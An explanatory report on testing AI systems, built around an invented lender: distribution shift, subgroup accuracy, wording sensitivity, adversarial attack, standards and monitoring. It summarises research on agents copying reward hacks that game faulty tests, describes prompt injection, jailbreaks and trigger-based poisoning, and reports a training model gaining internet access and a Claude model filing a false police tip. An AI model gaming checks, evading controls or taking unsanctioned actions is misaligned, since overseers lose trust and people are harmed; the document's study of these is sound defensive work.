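Here A(t, τ) is the accuracy on data from time τ of a model trained on data from time t. Suppose a lender's model correctly predicts the outcome for 94 percent of borrowers in an ordinary year and 88 percent in a recession, while a model trained on data from the recession reaches 90 percent in that recession. The ratio is 88/90, or 0.98. Of the six points lost, about four are due to the recession being harder to predict and two to the model's age, so retraining would not help much. The lender can calculate this only after it has enough data from the recession.

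### Simulating a change

A lender with no records from a recession has to simulate one, which requires knowing what would change. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates changes in the population from faults in the data. Suppose the average income in a lender's applications falls by 20 percent. Poorer people may be applying, or a software update may have started to leave out bonuses.

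The lender would simulate an increase in poorer applicants by giving low earners more weight in its old records. It would simulate a software fault that omits bonuses by subtracting them from the incomes in those records and leaving the repayment results unchanged. The formula may handle poorer applicants well but wrongly refuse people whose bonuses are missing, and repairing the software would fix only the second problem. In experiments with real datasets and simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved estimates of both current performance and the gain from a repair.

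Measuring only how much the inputs have changed can be misleading, because a large change can be harmless and a small one serious. Testing performance itself can take longer, since a lender may wait a year or more to see who repays. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) tested an alarm for changed inputs, set to give 5 percent false alarms in familiar conditions. The alarm went off for 43 percent of the data windows in one set of conditions where the model still worked well, but for only 13 percent in another where performance was severely worse.

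*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) tested a tumour-classification model on images from two outside sites. Both sets differed greatly from the original site's images, but the model became much less accurate on only one of them. A measured shift is therefore a reason to test a model's performance, but it can't replace the test.

### An average that hides a weak group

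Suppose the invented lender tests its payslip reader on 10,000 payslips:

| Payslips | Share of all payslips | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed | 95 percent | 96.3 percent | About 350 |
| Handwritten | 5 percent | 70 percent | 150 |
| All | 100 percent | 95.0 percent | About 500 |

The software reads 95.0 percent of all payslips correctly (0.95 × 96.3 + 0.05 × 70), but it misreads three in ten handwritten ones. Handwritten payslips make up a twentieth of the total and account for almost a third of the errors. People with handwritten payslips probably work for small employers or in private homes, so they may be among those who find it hardest to borrow elsewhere.

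Overall accuracy can also fall when the software is no worse at reading either type of payslip. If the lender starts to advertise to seasonal workers and handwritten payslips rise to 20 percent of the total, overall accuracy drops to 91.0 percent. A lender that knows the accuracy for each type could predict this drop before advertising.

Small groups need larger samples than random sampling would give them. A random sample of 1,000 payslips would contain about 50 handwritten ones. If the software reads 35 of them correctly, the measured accuracy is 70 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 56 to 81 percent. With 500 handwritten payslips and the same accuracy, the interval runs from about 66 to 74 percent. The lender should collect extra handwritten payslips, report each group separately, and weight each group by its real share when calculating the average.

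The lender also has to decide which groups to test, since nobody can test every combination of age, employer, language and phone camera. If it searches hundreds of small groups, the results for a few will look bad by chance. It should name in advance the groups it has reason to worry about, and use fresh data to test any others it discovers.

### What a test without failures proves

Now suppose the lender tests for a rarer and more serious error, in which the software reads a monthly income as ten times too high. It finds none in 3,000 payslips. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is

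(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails in 0.1 percent of trials, the chance of no failures in 3,000 trials is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. Observing no failures in 3,000 trials therefore supports, with 95 percent confidence, a failure rate below about 0.1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same limit. To support a rate below 0.01 percent, the lender would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16 percent.

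The conclusion holds only for the conditions the lender sampled. If just 150 of the payslips were handwritten, the test supports only the claim that the failure rate for that group is below about 2 percent. If none were from abroad, the test provides no direct evidence about foreign payslips, no matter how many domestic ones the lender adds.

The trials also have to be independent. If the lender photographs 100 payslips 30 times each, the 3,000 photos are not 3,000 independent trials, because the software may succeed or fail on all the photos of one payslip for the same reason. In the worst case, the test is equivalent to 100 trials and supports a limit of about 3 percent. A test report should state the sample's size and how the lender drew it.

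### How wording affects language models

The people who use a chatbot change, and so do their questions. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied this using messages people sent to OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. They trained small models on messages from one period, group of users or place, and tested them on messages from another. An AI judge compared each model's replies with those of a model trained on messages from the test conditions, and chose the better reply.

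Across 192 such settings, the models trained elsewhere lost 73 percent of the comparisons on average, and 88 percent when the messages came from a different group of users. A reply can lose a comparison and still be good enough, so these figures don't measure a fall in accuracy. The models were also smaller than those used in most commercial chatbots. The result matters most to a company that trains a small model on its existing customers' questions and then attracts different customers.

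A model can answer the same question differently when only the wording changes. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered benchmark questions without changing the correct answers, for example by adding typos or extra spaces or by paraphrasing. The changes lowered models' average performance by up to about 21 percent. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst word-level change lowered performance by an average of 6.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 percent for GPT-5 running with minimal reasoning. Newer models have replaced both. A single change altered the models' ranking in 63 percent of cases, so a small lead on a leaderboard is not a good reason for a lender to choose a supplier.

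The researchers also separate questions that are always hard from questions whose wording matters. If *Y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its variance splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = V(question) + V(wording)

Suppose a lender asks its chatbot ten questions, each worded ten ways, and gets 80 correct answers out of 100. The total variance in correctness is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the chatbot gets eight questions right and two wrong however they are worded, all the variance comes from the questions, and the lender can block those two topics. If it instead gets every question right in eight of the ten wordings, all the variance comes from the wording, and the lender can't tell which customers will get a wrong answer. For some models in the study, wording accounted for up to half of the variance.

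*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) reports a more dramatic result for eight smaller models. One of them, Phi-4, solved 93.4 percent of a set of school maths problems in their original wording. When a problem counted as correct only if the model also got every rephrasing right, its score fell to 38.2 percent. In one case, it added up the thickness of four books correctly, but replied that it lacked information when the problem was reworded as a series of questions.

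That second measure is very strict. The problems in the study had about 20 rephrasings each on average, and a model with an independent 95 percent chance of answering each of 20 rephrasings correctly would get all 20 right only 36 percent of the time. The size of the effect also depended on which AI models wrote, checked and marked the rephrasings. With other models in those roles, the average share of problems lost to rephrasing fell from 46 percent to as little as 34 percent.

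Rephrasing also turned some wrong answers into right ones, which helps explain why paraphrases only slightly lowered most models' average scores in *Brittlebench*. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) also found changes in both directions, and concludes that models' scores can't come only from memorising the benchmark. The invented lender should report both the average and the strict measure. The average estimates how often a customer gets a wrong answer, while the strict measure is more useful for questions where a single wrong answer could do serious harm, such as what happens after a missed payment.

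### Agents that work together

Some failures appear only when AI agents can see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied such failures in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed this test, or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent broke its instructions by writing code to produce the wrong answer.

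When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In other experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code that showed whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each submission. Of the agents that saw a cheating submission that had been accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Testing one agent at a time misses this because most of the cheating is caused by a teammate's accepted cheat. The low rate for single agents also understates the risk for a team. If 16 agents each have a 7 percent chance of cheating and act independently, the chance that at least one cheats is 69 percent. The others may then copy it. Once they do, their failures are no longer independent, so the calculation for 3,000 clean trials doesn't apply either.

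Part of the effect did not depend on teammates. In one experiment, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Single agents that read the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. A tester could have found this problem with one agent, but only by giving it the same instructions it would have in actual use.

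Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. The record still showed a method that worked, regardless of how the cheat was labeled. Warnings from an honest agent helped more when they came early. After a warning, 20 percent of agents copied a cheat with no label, but 82 percent copied one that the check had accepted.

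In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among those with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem, but cheating did carry over in another experiment, where agents continued in the same conversation.

The experiments used only programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat, so they don't establish how often this happens in ordinary work. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues (2026) found an earlier Claude model more likely to copy cheats than an OpenAI model, so the results don't support trusting one company's models in general.

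Suppose the invented lender uses several agents to check payslips against application forms. One of them might copy the income from the form instead of reading the payslip, and an automatic check would accept the result because the two figures match. The lender can test for copying without running the whole team by planting such an entry in the shared record and seeing what a single agent does next. It should also run the whole team, which may reveal shortcuts that nobody thought to plant. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests the agents can't see. The lender could use payslips whose income deliberately differs from the form.

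### Who should set the threshold

Article 15 leaves the provider to choose a threshold and defend it, although its customers bear the consequences of many of the errors. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, accepts in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* that standards may not be able to prescribe accuracy measures and thresholds for every high-risk system. It wants standards to include criteria that providers can use to show that their choices are appropriate and effective. Such criteria would rule out careless choices, but a provider can document a lenient threshold as thoroughly as a strict one. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* similarly offers criteria for adjusting robustness measures to the risk.

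A single error limit for every sector would make little sense. A 5 percent error rate may be tolerable for software that reads payslips if a loan officer checks the results, but not for software that reads doses from prescriptions. The JRC mentions standards in development for language and computer vision systems, but sorting systems by technology doesn't solve this problem, because both of these examples use computer vision.

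A sector's supervisor is better placed than a company to set the limit. A financial supervisor knows how a wrong refusal or an unaffordable loan harms people, and could give every lender the same test cases so that their results are comparable. It could also consult borrowers, which a company setting its own limit has little reason to do.

Sector limits can still do harm if they use the wrong measure. Suppose two lenders use the same payslip reader, and handwritten payslips make up 5 percent of the total at the first and 40 percent at the second. For each type of payslip, the software is as accurate at one lender as at the other, but its overall accuracy is 95.0 percent at the first and 85.8 percent at the second. A minimum overall accuracy of 90 percent would penalise the second lender for having more customers with handwritten payslips, and the lender could comply by turning those customers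 away. The supervisor should therefore set a separate limit for each group of customers and watch for lenders that stop serving one.

Fixed limits also go out of date, and companies may do no more than meet them. A supervisor can reduce both problems by revising the limits regularly and publishing each company's results. Sector limits are harder to set for a general-purpose model, which its supplier may sell to banks, hospitals and schools. For such a model, the limit should apply to the finished system in each sector, and the supplier should give its customers the test results they need.

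General standards are still useful for test procedures, such as how to define operating conditions, draw samples and report uncertainty. The planned European accuracy standard, *AI trustworthiness framework – Part 4*, suits this purpose because it is "not specific to any particular sector".

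## Testing against deliberate attack and misuse

Blurred payslips and reworded questions occur by accident, but an attacker deliberately looks for an input that the system handles badly. A low average error rate therefore offers little protection against attack. Random errors of up to 10 percent in stated income changed only 3 percent of the invented lender's past decisions, but any refused applicant could get approved by claiming a high enough income.

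Principle 1.4 covers misuse only if it is "foreseeable", but it sets no such limit on "other adverse conditions", so read literally it covers even an attack that nobody expected. Only the words "appropriately" and "unreasonable" limit the duty.

The OECD's due diligence guidance gives, as one example of a foreseeable harm, a case where numerous reports describe bad actors misusing similar AI systems. A lender that has read about customers talking other companies' chatbots into false promises should therefore test its own chatbot for this. Principle 1.2, on human rights and democratic values, is clearer than Principle 1.4 about who should guard against misuse. Since the 2024 revision, the OECD has called on AI actors themselves to have safeguards against intentional misuse, unintentional misuse and uses outside a system's intended purpose.

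### Four kinds of attack

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classify attacks for NIST by the type of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Most of the attacks that could affect the invented lender fall into four groups:

| Attack | What the attacker does | What the attacker needs | Invented example |
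|---|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs (evasion) | Changes an input so that a finished model gets it wrong | A way to submit inputs | Software misreads a doctored payslip that a person would read correctly |
| Poisoning | Corrupts the training data or the model itself | Some control over the data or the model's supply | False repayment records affect next year's weights |
| Malicious instructions (prompt injection) | Gives a language model orders that conflict with its owner's | The chat window, or a document that the model will read | A letter that a customer uploads contains an order to the chatbot |
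| Extraction | Obtains confidential information about the model, its data or its users | Usually repeated queries | The chatbot reveals another customer's details |

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it should process in the same stream of text. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its owner has restricted. The person using it may be an ordinary customer, so attack and misuse overlap for chatbots.

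Poisoning can be especially hard to notice because a poisoned model may behave normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. Vassilev and colleagues report that such behaviour can survive later safety training. In October 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said its joint work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested that poisoning may be easier than people had believed. The invented lender can control who edits its repayment records but has to rely on its supplier to protect the chatbot's training data.

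Real attackers often use simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. They found 100 that attackers had altered to avoid detection, using methods such as cropping or blurring images, which require no advanced mathematics. A lender with a small budget should therefore test for false incomes and edited payslips before it pays anyone to compute the best possible attack.

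### From an attacker to a test

A test of this kind has five steps:

1. State who the attacker is, what they want, what they can reach and know, and how much time and money they have.
2. Choose what counts as a successful attack.
3. Let a red team try to achieve it.
4. Fix what the red team found.
5. Repeat the old attacks, then try new ones designed to get around the fix.

When testing its chatbot, the hypothetical lender might assume that the attacker is a customer with a free evening, access to the chat window and no inside knowledge. It could count an attack as successful if the chatbot says it has approved a loan or reveals anything about another customer. A criterion such as "the chatbot behaves badly" would be too vague, because the testers and the chatbot's developers would disagree about which attacks met it.

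In a black-box test, the red team can only submit inputs and see outputs. In a white-box test, it knows everything about the model, including any defences. Few real attackers know that much, but a white-box test shows how bad the worst case is. Keeping the model secret also protects it less than it seems to, because an attacker can build a substitute model, find inputs that fool it and try them on the real one. Vassilev and colleagues report that these inputs often fool the real model too. The invented lender can run a white-box test on its scoring formula but not on its chatbot's model, which only the supplier can inspect.

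Companies are most tempted to skip the fifth step. Suppose a red team shows that an applicant who earns €2,000 a month and has missed one payment can get a small loan by claiming to earn €2,500, which raises the score from 55 to 60. The lender responds by requiring a payslip from everyone within 5 points of the pass mark. The same attack now fails every time, but an applicant who knows about the fix can claim €3,100, score 66 and avoid showing a payslip.

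Researchers have often broken published defences. Vassilev and colleagues report that one group bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs, and another defeated 13 defences by designing an attack for each. They recommend that people who propose a defence also try to break it. This is good advice, but a developer who wants to release a product has little reason to try hard, so a company should give the job to someone who has nothing to lose by finding a flaw.

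The retest should also cover ordinary use. A filter that blocks every message containing the word "approve" would stop some attacks, but it would also stop customers from asking when the lender will approve their loan. The red team should test the version customers will use, because developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which can make it easier to attack.

### Robust accuracy

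Ordinary accuracy is the share of test cases that a system gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right under every alteration that the test allows:

robust accuracy = (1/n) Σ 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Here *n* is the number of cases, xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is the correct output, *f* is the model, δ is the alteration and ε is its largest allowed size. The square bracket equals 1 if the model is right for every allowed alteration and 0 otherwise.

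Suppose a lender uses a system to read photos of payslips, and it reads 950 out of 1,000 correctly. A red team is allowed to alter each photo slightly, as long as a person can still read it, and finds alterations that cause errors on 330 of those 950. The system's ordinary accuracy is 95 percent, and its measured robust accuracy is 62 percent.

The 62 percent is an upper limit on robust accuracy, because the red team can't try every alteration, and one it missed might have fooled the software on more photos. A weak red team therefore overestimates robustness. Anyone who publishes robust accuracy should also state how large the alterations were allowed to be and describe the attacks.

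Developers can raise robust accuracy through adversarial training, which adds examples altered by an attack, labelled with the correct answers, to the training data. This usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Suppose it raises the payslip reader's robust accuracy to 75 percent but lowers its ordinary accuracy to 92 percent. If 10 of a lender's 10,000 applicants are skilled attackers, the change stops one or two of them but misreads about 300 more payslips from honest applicants. The lender would do better to keep the original software and have staff check the payslips for larger loans. The better choice could be different if attackers made up a tenth of all applicants.

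### A guarantee for small changes

Certified robustness methods give a lower limit on a model's robustness, because they rely on a proof rather than on the failure of particular attacks. One is randomised smoothing, which Lecuyer and colleagues proposed and Cohen and colleagues improved.

Suppose a lender's software classifies a photo of a payslip as genuine or forged. With randomised smoothing, it makes many copies of the photo, adds different random noise to each, classifies all the copies and returns the most common answer. A small alteration by an attacker is minor compared with the noise, so it can shift only a limited share of those answers. No alteration smaller than the radius *R* can change the overall answer:

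R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most common and second most common answers on a noisy copy. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. In practice the tester estimates both probabilities from a sample and uses cautious values, so the guarantee holds with a stated level of confidence.

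The tester measures the size of an alteration by squaring the change in each pixel, adding up the squares and taking the square root, then compares the result with the radius. If a photo has 10,000 pixels with brightness values from 0 to 1, a faint pattern that changes every pixel by 0.006 has a size of 0.6, which the guarantee covers. Rewriting one digit, the forgery a lender would worry about most, might change 50 pixels by 0.5 each. That gives a size of about 3.5, which the guarantee does not cover.

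Adding more noise doesn't necessarily help. Doubling σ to 1 would double the radius if the probabilities stayed the same, but noisier photos are harder to classify. If p_A fell to 0.6 and p_B rose to 0.4, the radius would shrink to about 0.25. The guarantee also covers only the stability of the answer, so software that mistakes a forged payslip for a genuine one can still be certified as stable.

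None of this applies to the misuse of chatbots. Text has no natural equivalent of a small change in brightness, because adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewording can preserve it. A person misusing a chatbot is also not limited to small changes and can write anything, over as many messages as they like. Often they do not alter an input at all, but openly ask for something harmful.

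### Why one success rate is not enough

Attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If an attack has a 1 percent chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A red team that tried each such attack once would report that the chatbot resisted about 99 percent of them.

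| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 10 percent | 63 percent | Over 99.9 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 1 percent | 10 percent | 63 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 0.1 percent | 1 percent | 10 percent |

To keep the risk of a successful attack at 1 percent over 100 attempts, the lender needs each attempt to have about a 0.01 percent chance of success. As with the payslip reader, supporting that figure would take about 30,000 trials without a successful attack, which is more than most manual red teams can run.

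Real attempts are rarely independent, because an attacker learns from each refusal, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. Two chatbots with the same average success rate for attacks can also have very different weaknesses. Suppose a red team tries 100 different messages on each of two chatbots. On the first, every message works 1 percent of the time. On the second, one message always works and the other 99 never do. Both averages are 1 percent. The second chatbot's weakness is easier to fix, but it is worse once somebody posts the message online, because then everyone's first attempt succeeds.

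Limiting the number of attempts, which the OECD lists among its technical tools, helps to some extent. If a lender blocks an account after five suspicious messages, the attacker's chance of success falls from 63 percent to about 5 percent, but an attacker with 20 accounts can still make 100 attempts. A useful report would therefore give the success rate per attempt, the number of attempts, the time or money spent before the first success, and how reliably a successful attack can be repeated.

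### How defences held up in 2025 and 2026

Defences have become harder to break, but testers who adapt their attacks still break many of them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. A company buying a filter should therefore ask whether the vendor's testers knew how the filter worked when they attacked it.

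By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 advanced systems over two years. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. But for certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on requests in general, rose from minutes to several hours.

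That is real progress, but several hours is a short time for a criminal group, and attackers can automate the expert work. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Cost may be a better measure of robustness than hours. In July 2026, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* compared how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into assisting with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under identical conditions, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. This shows that the weakness of the first two was avoidable, because competitors had already built more resistant models. Another method or a larger budget might still break the other two.

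Attackers who can modify a model are harder to stop. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute assessed publicly downloadable protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering was effective, but its effect did not necessarily last after further training.

These results are of limited use to the hypothetical lender. A supplier may have spent millions on preventing its model from helping people make weapons without spending anything to prevent it from promising loans. The lender has to test for such promises itself, because only the lender would regard them as a serious failure.

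### The draft European cybersecurity standard

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act includes requirements for resistance to attack, and CEN and CENELEC's joint committee is writing a separate standard for it. The committee submitted the draft, prEN 18282, to enquiry in May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027. The draft is not yet a European Standard and gives no presumption of conformity.

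The draft covers high-risk systems, though providers of other systems may use it. It sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five problems: data poisoning, model poisoning, altered inputs, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model itself. Providers also have to identify the relevant threats, test against them and document the results. The clauses on testing cover red teaming and how much the attacker is assumed to know.

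prEN 18282 does not cover ordinary cybersecurity, such as protecting servers and passwords. A lender could therefore follow the standard carefully and still lose its repayment records to someone who guessed an administrator's password.

The draft is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is good enough. That would go well beyond Principle 1.4, but the clause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, so it is unlikely to set pass marks for particular uses. The draft also gives only about a page to threats to generative models. Where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", a provider may use alternative measures if it justifies them in its technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible while methods are changing quickly, but it leaves much of the decision to the provider.

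### Impossible robustness and unreasonable risk

Nobody can promise complete robustness. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine-learning methods lack the kind of security proofs found in modern cryptography. They also cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it, which is a problem for anyone who relies on training to make a model behave. Likewise, prEN 18282 states that eliminating all cybersecurity risks is impossible.

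The OECD's Principle 1.4 rules out only "unreasonable" risk. If it required perfect resistance to attack, no chatbot could comply. Vassilev and colleagues similarly argue that testing can't rule out every attack, but can close off enough of them that the rest require more effort or skill than most attackers have.

A company could excuse a poor defence by pointing out that no defence is perfect. The NIST taxonomy doesn't help to decide whether a defence is adequate, because by design it makes no recommendation on how much risk to accept. The OECD points out that consumer protection and other existing laws already identify unreasonable safety risks, but leaves governments to decide how far those laws apply to AI.

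One workable way to judge a company's defences is to compare them with what competitors already do. FAR.AI proposed a minimum standard alongside its leaderboard, made up entirely of defences that some developers already run in their products. A company that lacks one of these defences can hardly call it impossible, though it might have a good reason to use a different one. The weakness of this test is that every company in an industry can pass it while neglecting the same risk.

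The consequences of a successful attack matter at least as much as its likelihood. Suppose a lender's chatbot can approve loans of €3,000, and an attacker has a 1 percent chance of getting one with each attempt. An attacker who tries up to 100 times and stops after one loan has an expected gain of about €1,900. If the chatbot can only answer questions and a loan officer approves every loan, the same attacker gets only a false promise of a loan. The chatbot is equally easy to fool in both cases, but only the first lender is taking an unreasonable risk. That lender could remove most of the risk by having a loan officer approve every loan, without improving the model, so the impossibility of a perfect defence doesn't excuse it.

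This solution isn't available for every kind of misuse. When a model gives someone dangerous knowledge, the output itself is the harm, and no loan officer reviews the answer before it is used. A single successful attack may be enough, so a defence that holds for several hours could be reasonable for a shop's chatbot but not for a model that can help design a weapon. The developer of such a model may have to restrict who can use it or withhold the capability altogether.

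## Monitoring, overriding, repairing and retiring the system

A system that passes every test before release can still fail a year later. Clause b of the OECD's Principle 1.4, on overriding, repairing and decommissioning systems, does not specify who must be able to intervene, although the OECD's summary mentions "human interaction". The provider, the company using the system, a regulator or an automatic switch could intervene, but only after someone or something detects the problem.

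The OECD's due diligence guidance suggests that companies develop incident monitoring, contingency plans for failures, and ways to retire a system without creating new risks. It gives each a single line, so companies have to work out the procedures themselves. The EU's AI Act is clearer about who intervenes. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse an output and stop the system.

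### What to log

Monitoring starts with logs, the records that a system makes automatically as it runs. The draft European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, went to enquiry in May 2026, and its planned publication date is 30 May 2027, about six months before the high-risk duties begin. It requires a system to be able to record events throughout its lifecycle for several purposes. One applies only to remote biometric identification. The others would apply to the invented lender's scoring formula:

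| Purpose of the log | What the invented lender could record |
|---|---|
| Identify situations in which the system may present a risk | Scores computed from implausible incomes or incomplete payment records |
| Identify possible substantial modifications | Every change to the weights or the pass mark, with the date and who approved it |
| Support monitoring after release | Inputs, score, formula version and, later, whether the borrower repaid |
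| Help deployers monitor the system | Every case in which a loan officer departed from the score, and why |

The draft treats the absence of an expected change as an event. Suppose the lender's repayment records normally update every night, but one night they don't. The formula would keep scoring people with old data, and a log of only what the formula did would show nothing unusual.

The provider decides how much traceability is appropriate to the system's purpose, but if the system could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until somebody can identify the harm and trace its cause. The AI Act's general minimum of six months may be too short for credit, because a borrower can default after 14 months and a pattern of unfair refusals may take a year to show up. Keeping logs longer also means holding data on people's incomes and debts longer, so the lender should replace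 names with codes where it can.

In the draft, traceability means that an authority can tell from the logs whether the system ran as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. A lender's faulty formula could pass that check, so the lender also has to measure how well the formula works.

### Measuring drift

While the lender waits for repayment results, it can watch whether its applicants are changing. Credit analysts often use the population stability index (PSI), which compares the shares of applicants in each group at two points in time:

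PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of applicants in group *i* when the lender built the formula, and aᵢ is the share now. Suppose the share of the invented lender's applicants earning less than €2,500 a month has risen from 50 to 70 percent, and the share earning more has fallen from 50 to 30 percent. The lower-income group contributes 0.2 × ln(1.4), or 0.067, and the higher-income group contributes −0.2 × ln(0.6), or 0.102, so the index is about 0.17.

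By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large one. At 0.17 the lender should investigate, but like any measure of changed inputs, the index doesn't show whether accuracy fell. Suppose the formula misjudges 9 percent of the lower-income group and 6 percent of the higher-income group, and those rates stay the same:

| Lower-income and higher-income shares | PSI | Overall error rate |
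|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 percent | 0 | 7.5 percent |
| 70 and 30 percent | 0.17 | 8.1 percent |
| 30 and 70 percent | 0.17 | 6.9 percent |

The index is the same in the last two rows, although the formula makes more mistakes in one and fewer in the other. The index can also stay at zero while the formula gets worse, as when the same kinds of people apply but missed payments stop predicting default.

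Investigators would first establish whether the applicants really changed or the data are faulty. They would then check a sample of decisions in each income group, using early signs such as missed first payments until full repayment results are available.

The index also rises by chance when the samples are small. With 20 groups and 200 applicants in each of the two samples, it would average about 0.19 even if nothing had changed. A lender that divides its applicants into too many groups could therefore carry out an unnecessary investigation every month.

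### Setting alarm levels

An alarm level is the result at which somebody has to act. Suppose the invented lender makes 500 loans a month and 4 percent of new borrowers normally miss their first payment, which is 20 people. It wants to know quickly if the rate rises to 6 percent. Two possible alarm levels compare as follows:

| Missed first payments that trigger the alarm | Chance of a false alarm in an ordinary month | Chance of an alarm in a month when the rate is 6 percent |
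|---|---|---|
| 29 or more | 3 percent | 60 percent |
| 35 or more | 0.1 percent | 20 percent |

An alarm level of 29 missed payments gives the lender about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm in an ordinary year, while with a level of 35 it would probably miss the change for several months. The lender can use both, starting an investigation at 29 and pausing automatic approvals at 35, though clause b doesn't help it choose these numbers.

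Each alarm also needs a named person with the authority to act on it, and a deputy for holidays. The head of credit risk is a reasonable choice at the invented lender, but the head of sales is not, because pausing approvals would make the sales department miss its targets.

### Stopping a system quickly

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company controls its most advanced models, including a central system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, model output also stops if this system goes down. That is a sensible design, because the model doesn't keep producing output when the system meant to halt it has failed.

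OpenAI's 35 seconds for stopping a training job are counted from the decision to stop it. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a case in September in which a model in training gained limited internet access. OpenAI's monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the job stopped only about two and a half hours after that. OpenAI is trying to reduce the 35 seconds to zero. Judging by the September case, it would save far more time by shortening the period between the alert and the decision to stop.

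OpenAI's system covers research jobs, so it would not help a hypothetical lender whose chatbot starts promising loans. The lender needs its own way to turn the chatbot off, and could replace it with a phone number.

How fast a company must be able to stop a system depends on how soon its outputs do harm. If the invented lender pays out each loan the morning after approval, staff have several hours to catch a mistake. The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, has clauses on the time available to react and on cases where people can't intervene in real time, according to the contents list that DIN published. It also treats four kinds of intervention separately. At the invented lender, they could work like this:

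- **Disregard:** a loan officer ignores the score and assesses the application from the documents.
- **Override:** the officer approves an applicant whom the formula refused.
- **Reverse:** the lender withdraws a refusal it has already sent.
- **Safe state:** the formula stops, and new applications wait for a person.

### How long failures can go unnoticed

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes cases in which Claude models took actions they should not have taken on real websites. The company found that the cases had minimal real-world impact. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that in one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. The tip had been marked as spam and never reached investigators.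 The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. Anthropic may have found the tip some time before then, so detection may have taken less than 81 days.

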